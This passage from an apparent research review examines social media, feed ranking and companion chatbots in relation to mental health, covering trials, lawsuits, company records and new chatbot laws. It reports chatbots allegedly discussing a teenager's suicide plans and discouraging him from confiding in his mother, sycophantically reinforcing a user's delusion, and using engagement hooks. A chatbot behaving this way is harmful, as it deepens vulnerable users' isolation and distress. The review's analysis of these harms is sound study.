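The evidence suggests that heavy social media use is more likely to do some harm, particularly to girls, than to have no effect. It is much less clear that social media caused most of the decline in teenage mental health. Felton explains why small effects in trials don't rule this out, but that explanation isn't evidence that larger effects exist. Randomly assigning whole schools to restrict social media would be a better test, because friends would cut back together.

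### Experiments that change only the feed

Even firm evidence that social media harms people wouldn't show that engagement ranking is responsible. Facebook had no news feed during the college rollout, so a social network can apparently worsen mental health without one. It may do so just by making it easier to see how well other people seem to be doing.

The few experiments that changed only the feed have found little effect on well-being. In the seven-week X experiment described earlier, switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed did not significantly change well-being. The Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months during the 2024 US election campaign. The new rankings had no effect on well-being, but users reported more negative experiences. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down the feed and found no significant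 lasting effect on emotions.

These experiments focused on politics, and their published results cover little about loneliness or social comparison, which a feed full of holidays and perfect bodies might affect more than political arguments do. The closest evidence comes from experiments that limited students' time on social media and also looked at whom they followed. In a 2021 experiment that Dolan describes, following real-life friends was associated with less loneliness, and following strangers with more depression. In a 2023 trial, students compared themselves with others less when they also muted strangers on Instagram and gave up TikTok. But one of the Carleton experiments, which included a group required to interact only with people they knew, found no benefit to mental health.

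Changing the ranking could improve wellbeing more than leaving the app, which helps by only 0.06 SD, because leaving removes the app's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose contact with friends on Facebook improves wellbeing by 0.10 SD and the ranking worsens it by 0.16 SD. Leaving Facebook would then help by 0.06 SD, but keeping Facebook and fixing the ranking would help by 0.16 SD. The feed experiments so far give no sign of such a large effect, though none has tested a feed designed to reduce loneliness or social comparison. Solheim and Wang (2026) have registered a laboratory experiment, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, on how people interact with content and how it affects their wellbeing.

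### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 SD can come from very different effects on individuals. Suppose 100 people leave an app:

| What happens to them | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| All 100 improve by 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 6 improve by 1 SD and 94 stay the same | 0.06 SD |
| 16 improve by 1 SD, 10 get worse by 1 SD and 74 stay the same | 0.06 SD |

If only six people benefit and each improves by 1 SD, the app had been doing them serious harm, because 1 SD is nearly four times the effect of the average psychological intervention. If 16 improve and ten get worse, the app had been harming some people and helping others. Both cases can produce the same average, so readers can't distinguish them when a trial reports only the average.

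A small effect on everyone can matter too. If 10% of users score low enough to count as seriously distressed, and everyone's score improves by 0.06 SD, that share falls to about 9%. Among 10 million users, this means roughly 100,000 fewer seriously distressed people. The Happier Lives Institute makes a similar argument about an effect of 0.09 SD, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*.

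Researchers cannot observe the same person both leaving and keeping an app over the same weeks, so they study whether effects differ between people indirectly, for example by comparing groups. In the 2020 election trial, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and not significant. This fits concerns about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the overall difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062).

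In the larger trial, leaving Facebook did not help people who were unhappier at the start significantly more than others. If six in every 100 people gained 1 SD and all of them were in the unhappier half, that half would improve by 0.12 SD on average and the other half would not improve. The trial was probably large enough to detect this difference, so the result is evidence against serious harm confined to the unhappier half. However, the smaller trial before the 2018 midterms found larger benefits for people who were unhappier at the start. The people most at risk may also share something the surveys didn't measure, such as being bullied online.

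Another clue is how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 1 SD for six in every 100 users would raise the standard deviation of scores among those who left by about 3% if the six were typical, but lower it by about 10% if they were the unhappiest. Detecting a 3% change would take thousands of people in each group. Researchers could also turn the same people's access on and off at random several times to see who repeatedly felt better without it, though the effects of one period might carry over into the next.

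Very rare harms would be even harder to detect. Suppose an app doubled the risk of a crisis that would otherwise affect one person in 1,000 during a trial. Among 5,000 users, researchers would expect ten cases instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect it reliably, they would need more than 20,000 people in each group. They would also have to check medical records, because a mood questionnaire could miss these crises.

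## Severe harm: individual cases, company records and court findings

Evidence about harms too rare for trials to detect comes mainly from lawsuits, psychiatrists' case reports, chat logs and companies' own files. It is much more detailed than questionnaire data but less representative, because most of the people involved came to a court's or hospital's attention only after something had gone wrong.

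### Deaths that families link to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer of Character.AI that October. She alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the app's chatbot characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, *From Reliance to Overreliance*, 2026).

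Character.AI argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, but a judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm.

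The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that the chatbot discussed his suicide plans with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

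A chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still, in other messages, lead a boy to feel that it understood him better than his family did. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind an isolated person is most likely to have.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four over deaths and three over delusions and other psychological harm. Chat logs make such cases unusually well documented, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone may talk to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and its replies may then help, do nothing or make things worse.

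### Delusions

Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described one of the first detailed clinical cases in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and assured her that she wasn't crazy. The delusions cleared up with treatment but returned months later, again after poor sleep and heavy chatbot use.

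The relapse strengthens the case that the chatbot contributed, but doesn't prove it. The woman also took prescription stimulants, and both stimulants and lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis. Mania often makes people sleep less and talk more, so spending long nights with a chatbot can be an early symptom as well as a cause. The most plausible explanation is probably that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion in someone who is already vulnerable. A sycophantic chatbot may keep agreeing when a friend would usually have expressed doubt.

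In Denmark, Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. Staff could record chatbot use only if they knew about it, so the true number may be higher. In the New York Times investigation described earlier, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

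### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently given.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
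| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, the calculation is 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000. The same person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. About one in 20 US adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. The estimates don't distinguish between people ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend and people it harmed. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

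OpenAI also warned that small errors can change the numbers considerably because these conversations are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to a row. Even if the true figures were much lower, ChatGPT would still be talking to a very large number of people at dangerous moments, so a slight change in how it responds could matter a great deal.

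### When reliance turns into harm

Nguyen and colleagues studied how often signs of overreliance and signs of harm occur together. They define overreliance as turning to a chatbot for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing 41 that consisted only of role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance.

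At least one of these signs of overreliance appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in fewer than 10% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in only 12 conversations (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 showed none. A safety system that raised an alarm at every sign of overreliance would therefore mostly interrupt conversations with no visible harm.

No single behaviour reliably went with harm. The combination of factors mattered, such as dependence on the chatbot, deference to its judgement, distress, and having few other sources of support. This resembles the earlier finding that wellbeing is lowest among companion users with small social networks who seek emotional support from the app.

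The study provides little evidence of how reliance turns into harm over time, because half of the donors whose logs had usable dates had histories covering a few hours or less. Transcripts also show harm only if the user mentions it, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may not mention that.

All of those donors were adults. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) covers teenagers, using 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. The posts describe comfort, a place to explore one's identity, and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence, disrupted schoolwork, and chatbots replacing friends. People felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the chatbot was artificial.

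Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that three things make a relationship with a chatbot feel mutual: its responses to what the user has just said, its memory of their shared past, and its apparent personality. That memory creates a risk, regardless of what the chatbot says, that users will experience the loss of a relationship if the company changes the model or the service goes down. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

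The Reddit study can't show how common any of this is among teenagers. Its search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or problems in the writer's social life, so it was bound to find many such problems. A language model estimated which writers were aged 13 to 17 from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. It was about 91% accurate in a check of 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

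### What company records show

Social media companies have studied their own users for years, and lawsuits have made many of the results public. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) quotes internal documents from the state's case against Meta. In a May 2020 presentation, Meta staff wrote that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens" and described interactions as the currency on Instagram. They also explained how fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and less time on the app.

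This is strong evidence that people at Meta understood how the need to belong drives engagement. Earlier sections showed that a ranking system can act on that need without anyone intending it, but here staff explicitly described the need and linked it to the company's usage metrics. That doesn't mean they knew the result was harmful, and a firm could use the same insight to build something good.

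In an August 2022 presentation on late-night use, Meta staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. Damon McCoy, an expert witness, testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns".

Some of the most serious company records concern features that suggest new contacts. An internal test in June 2019 at Meta, Instagram's owner, found that teenagers made up 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse. In an internal chat from October 2020, staff attributed 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to People You May Know, a feature that suggests people to befriend. Wellbeing trials would not have detected this, because they measure the average user's mood, not who contacts children.

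#### Body image and the shelved deactivation study

The Wall Street Journal first published some of Meta's research on teenagers in 2021. In one internal survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both findings are self-reported, and people may not know how an app affects them. Even so, the survey gave Meta a specific warning about teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies.

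A deactivation experiment would be better evidence, and Meta ran one in 2020 with the research firm Nielsen. Lawyers for US school districts describe the study, Project Mercury, in court filings from November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. According to the filings, it told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the findings, though some of its own researchers thought they were valid. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

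Meta's objection is reasonable, because participants' expectations can distort nearly all experiments of this kind, but the usual remedy is a better experiment, such as the 2020 election trial. That trial's modest result gives no reason to think that the average effect in the shelved study was very large.

TikTok, like Meta, studied compulsive use. Passages from its records that became public in 2024 show that its staff estimated it takes 260 videos to form a habit, which a person can watch in about half an hour. TikTok said that the states suing it had picked misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context. All of these company records should be read with that concern in mind, because lawyers choose the most damaging pages from millions, and one employee's remark in a chat may not reflect what the company believed.

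### Verdicts and settlements over social media

The first personal injury case to reach a verdict concerned a young woman known in court as K.G.M. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed her and awarded $6 million in damages, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but she refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

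A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled in October during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was then the only defendant, and on 2 November, during the trial, it settled with two teenagers who said the app's design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026)).

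#### New Mexico

In the first of two stages in New Mexico's case, a jury decided in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total came to $375 million. The number of violations is not a count of injured children. The jury concluded that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

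Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled, on 6 August, that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. He called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million over five years, mostly for treatment, and to limit like counts, notifications and monthly hours of use for under-18s.

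Biedscheid refused to order changes to the ranking algorithms, endless scrolling or autoplay, although he agreed that such features contribute to problematic use. He thought that forcing Meta to change how it presents content would probably violate its right to free speech, and that only legislators or regulators should restrict features that the whole industry uses. He also reduced the payment because rivals such as TikTok and Snapchat had contributed to the harm. Meta intends to appeal, according to *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

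#### The states' trial in August

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of addicting children by design, misleading the public and illegally collecting data on under-13s. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental health. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on safety.

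The trial lasted just over a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps for under-18s. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day, no visible like counts and the option of a non-personalised feed. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

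Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta must pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same sum. Meta said that it wanted to "get this right for parents and teens" and had set a new standard for the industry. Because Meta settled, the jury never ruled on whether its apps had harmed children.

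Many other cases remain. More than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance suits against social media companies, according to KSL NewsRadio.

### What a verdict does and does not establish

Techno Sapiens' *What we're missing about the social media verdict* explains that a jury in a case like K.G.M.'s has to decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the companies were negligent. It must decide whether they had a duty to protect children, whether they failed to meet it by designing features they knew were harmful or by not warning people, and whether that failure was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The first two are largely questions about how a company ought to behave, which no experiment could answer.

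Only the last is about cause and effect, and the standard of proof is lower than in science. A juror who puts the chance of causation at 60% should find for the plaintiff, but most researchers would call an equally likely hypothesis unresolved. Courts can't wait for better data, because refusing to decide would in effect favour the company.

The verdict also concerns one person, whose lawyers had an incentive to bring a strong case, so it can't show how many others have been similarly harmed. It doesn't contradict the trials described earlier, because a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people.

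Courts can compel a company to hand over its records and question its executives under oath, which researchers usually can't do. The internal documents from the New Mexico case are better evidence of what Meta knew than anything outsiders could have obtained by studying its apps.

#### How many cases social media caused in New Mexico

Biedscheid's ruling is closer to a scientific claim than the Los Angeles verdict, because it is about a whole state. He relied on Zachary Ward, an expert witness who analysed a survey of New Mexico's young people. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that would not exist without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, he put the share at 21%. These figures imply that nearly half of all children in the age group have a concern (0.10 / 0.21 = 48%), so the category, which includes losing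 sleep, must be broad.

Estimates like these depend on how much of the link between social media and poor mental health is causal. Suppose 20 of 100 light users and 30 of 100 heavy users have depression. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it accounts for 10 of the 50 cases, or 20%. If half of the difference exists because depressed teenagers spend more time online, heavy use accounts for 5 of the 50, or 10%.

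The 2020 election trial showed that estimates from ordinary surveys can be badly wrong in either direction. Justin McCrary, an expert for Meta, criticised Ward's analysis, but Biedscheid thought McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete. A judge has to choose between the experts who appear in court, so Biedscheid's preference for Ward's estimate doesn't make 21% a reliable measurement. Researchers should treat it as one side's estimate that survived cross-examination.

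#### Whether design can be separated from content

A US law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. He imagines an Instagram with all the same features on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content. Eric Goldman, a law professor he quotes, calls the line between design and decisions about what to publish "illusory".

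Before the trial, the companies also objected that the plaintiffs' experts had not separated the effects of design from those of other people's posts, and had relied on research that doesn't separate them either (*JCCP Sargon Ruling*, 2025). This is largely true of the research. A deactivation experiment, for example, removes the posts, the notifications and the ranking all at once.

But Masnick concludes too much from the paint example. It shows that design does no harm without content people want to watch, but design could still make that content more harmful. A slot machine that never paid out would not addict anyone either, but that doesn't make the design of slot machines irrelevant. Researchers can separate the effects of design and content by keeping the posts the same and changing how an app delivers them. Piccardi and colleagues came close to this when they moved hostile posts up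 and down people's feeds on X, which changed how people felt about their political opponents.

In *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), lawyers for the school districts argue that they need not rule out every cause other than design, and that juries routinely deal with harms that have several causes. The judge in K.G.M.'s case took a similar view before the trial. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she wrote that Meta could argue to the jury that content had caused the injuries, but that K.G.M. had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor.

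That is a good answer in court, where the question is whether a company contributed enough to the harm to be responsible. It doesn't show how much of the harm would disappear if the company changed a particular feature, and the experiments described earlier help little with that. Turning off notifications for a week didn't reduce phone use, and none of those experiments tested endless scrolling or autoplay on its own. An engineer who wants to make the app safer needs to know which features did the damage, although a jury can reasonably hold a company responsible for the whole set without knowing this.

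## Changes to training, design and law, and what they achieve

### Five other ways to rank a feed

If ranking by engagement harms people, the most direct remedy is to rank by something else. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first 30 to 50 posts in each feed to the researchers' server and displayed the altered version. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged.

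The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that pass the usual threshold for significance.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Positive experiences (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Do the same, and move down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
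| Swap political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Swap political posts for ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add credible news from varied outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

The reduction in polarisation is real but tiny. Stray and colleagues also express it as a 1.5-degree narrowing, on a 100-point scale, of the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. They equate this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarisation, but the change on this measure just misses statistical significance by itself. The gap also seems to have narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which may not benefit those who value belonging to it.

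Wellbeing did not change (−0.003 SD), and the margin of error makes an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely. None of the five rankings was designed to improve wellbeing.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the sample, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Drop-out was similar in every group, so the comparison is still fair, but the results describe people willing to run research software for months. The extension also worked only on computers. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone, on phones as well, might have a larger effect, especially if creators began to write different posts.

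The paper's subtitle claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" is overstated for Facebook. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of roughly 7%, which few platforms would accept. But time on X rose by about 11%, which supports Stray and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should assume a platform has already found the ranking that is best for its own business.

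### Asking users, and looking for agreement

Platforms already use some signals other than engagement to rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pools the knowledge of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Much of its public evidence comes from leaked company documents.

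One method is to ask a random sample of users about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. The platform trains a model on the answers, uses it to predict how other users would answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. This is a practical version of the stated-preference timeline that Milli and colleagues simulated. Five of the seven platforms were using such surveys. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

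Predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend heavily on wording, because people rarely give less than 4 out of 5 when the question sets a low standard. A company can try different questions until one justifies a change it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees say the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

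Another method, called bridging, favours posts that opposing groups both approve of. Suppose a post about a new railway scores 3 out of 5 with each party, while an attack on a politician scores 5 with one and 2 with the other. Ranking by average approval puts the attack first, with 3.5 against 3. A bridging system that ranks each post by the lower of its two scores would put the railway post first, with 3 against 2.

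Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study which found that comments with politically varied support were of much higher quality. But in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking based on appeal to both parties did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it cut time on X by about a sixth. That ranking used a language model's predictions of how each party would react, which the researchers had not systematically checked, so ranking by real approval from both sides might work better.

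Showing posts in chronological order has a clearer drawback. When some users were given a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. Both platforms' engagement ranking already demoted low-quality material, and the chronological feed removed that safeguard.

### Whether firms would give up engagement

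A change to ranking can have opposite effects on short-term and long-term engagement. This is the best reply to critics of these proposals, who object that a company paid for attention will never adopt a ranking that gets less of it. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months.

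Launch tests usually last a week or two, too short to catch either reversal. Many of the experts at the workshop believed that quality signals often improve retention. They were less sure about surveys. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was linked to higher retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

A company that looks further ahead will therefore drop some harmful material for its own benefit. This helps users only where their interests match the company's, and they do not match when people keep returning because they fear being left out. No firm is likely to volunteer for a measure as costly as Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts.

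Moehring and colleagues propose rules to make companies give more weight to long-term effects. Platforms would have to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an outsider audit them. They would also have to disclose how they judge the teams that design recommender systems. They would have to design the default feed for minors to serve long-term value, or leave it unpersonalised if they didn't know what that value was. Comparing exempt users with others would show whether design changes bring people back, but surveys would also be needed to show whether people were glad they came.

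Past surveys give little reason to expect large average gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing. Changes with narrower aims work better, and may prevent serious harm without affecting the average. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, which matters because in Meta's own test its systems often recommended teenagers to groomers. YouTube has changed its recommender to show less unhealthy content to the 5% of viewers most exposed to it.

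### Limits, reminders and settings

Reminders to stop are easy to ignore. According to TikTok's internal records, a prompt after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Telling people to cut down also achieved little in the Carleton experiments, and the notification trials described earlier had mixed results.

Delays before an app opens look more promising. David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they tap on certain apps, then asks whether they still want to open them. Users backed out 36% of the time, and after six weeks they were trying to open those apps 37% less often. They had installed one sec to cut down, so it would probably do less for other people.

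Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any ranking control beyond following accounts, although one had raised that share as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find. The default setting also has a large effect. According to Meta's documents, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default and let users bring them back.

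However, hiding likes did little for the average user. In an internal Instagram study, it reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing. Courts and regulators have made hidden like counts a standard remedy, but on this evidence the remedy is likely to achieve little on its own.

### Safeguards in chatbots

After the GPT-4o episode and the first lawsuits, OpenAI added break reminders and parental controls to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to improve replies to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI said replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new version followed the guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous one.

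OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the tests. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so 97% agreement with OpenAI's automated grader cannot mean that 97% of replies were right. The figures also describe only ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether people in distress fared better.

A test from the same period by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a much worse impression. The group put 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and GPT-5, and judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the developers' version, which lacked ChatGPT's extra protections, and had done so before the October update. The objection is fair, and both models are now old, but the test shows why outsiders need to check a company's report of improvement.

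Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day. Two months earlier, campaigners from ParentsTogether Action had posed as children on the app for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions. A ban removes that risk for every teenager it reaches, along with the comfort and conversation practice that teenagers describe on Reddit. Whether they are better off depends partly on what they do instead, and those who move to a less careful app may not benefit.

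#### The cost of taking a companion away

Withdrawing a chatbot or one of its features can harm users. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users wrote that their companion had become a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning in the reaction. The company soon restored the feature for existing customers. Users similarly protested over the withdrawal of GPT-4o and grieved when Soulmate closed.

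Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that this cost is hard to avoid by making a chatbot colder, since sadness about losing access rose with every version. A safer design may therefore be best for new users but painful for those already attached. Companies could give notice, let people keep their conversations and make the change gradually. They could test whether a gradual change helps by randomly assigning users to a sudden or gradual one and asking both groups how they feel some weeks later.

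### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 243 required operators to disclose that the chatbot was an AI and to have a protocol for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. If an operator knew a user was a minor, the law also required break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content.

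In September 2026 California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. New York passed its own law in October. The table compares what the two laws require of chatbots that talk to under-18s, based on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) for California and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) for New York.

| Behaviour | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
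| Claiming to have feelings | Barred | Barred |
| Flattery | Barred if excessive for the context | Barred |
| Claiming a relationship | Bars romantic interest and claims of a special bond | Bars any personal relationship |
| Asking about feelings unprompted | No specific rule | Barred |
| Discouraging breaks | Barred | No specific rule |
| Using earlier conversations | Off by default | Bars personal or health information from earlier sessions |
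| Notifications | Off by default | No specific rule |
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No limit |

In California, only a parent can change the defaults. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the barred behaviour, assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, and submit to independent audits. Both laws apply to more than apps sold as companions. California's covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with some exceptions, so Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general-purpose assistants.

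These lists match quite closely the behaviours researchers have documented. Brinsa notes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave. But New York's list may miss the "before you go" hook, the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, because the hook neither expresses feeling nor flatters the user. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits the hook better.

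The evidence gives less support to the time limits. If a daily personal conversation can make people lonelier, as the French trial suggests, a two-hour limit will not prevent that, though it may protect sleep and schoolwork. The restrictions on memory are also a guess, since memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

New York's version of the memory rule could backfire. It bars a chatbot from using anything about a minor's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. Read literally, the rule would require the chatbot to ignore that a child talked about suicide the day before. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

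New York also bars replies that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of safety guardrails. This provision addresses the cause most directly, but it will be hard to apply because optimisation happens in training and testing and is rarely evident from a single reply. A prosecutor would need the company's experiment records.

Businesses object that the laws forbid useful behaviour. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argued that an earlier draft would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. In California, according to a State Assembly analysis, trade associations called the duties too prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups said the costs would fall disproportionately on them. OpenAI, however, supported Adam's Law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck,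 a policy analyst, who thinks it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's law. Her concern has some merit, since a good tutor does ask whether a pupil is frustrated.

It is too early to evaluate either law. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's new duties begin on 1 July. California's audits will check whether companies comply, but they won't measure whether children are less lonely or safer.

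### China's rules on human-like AI

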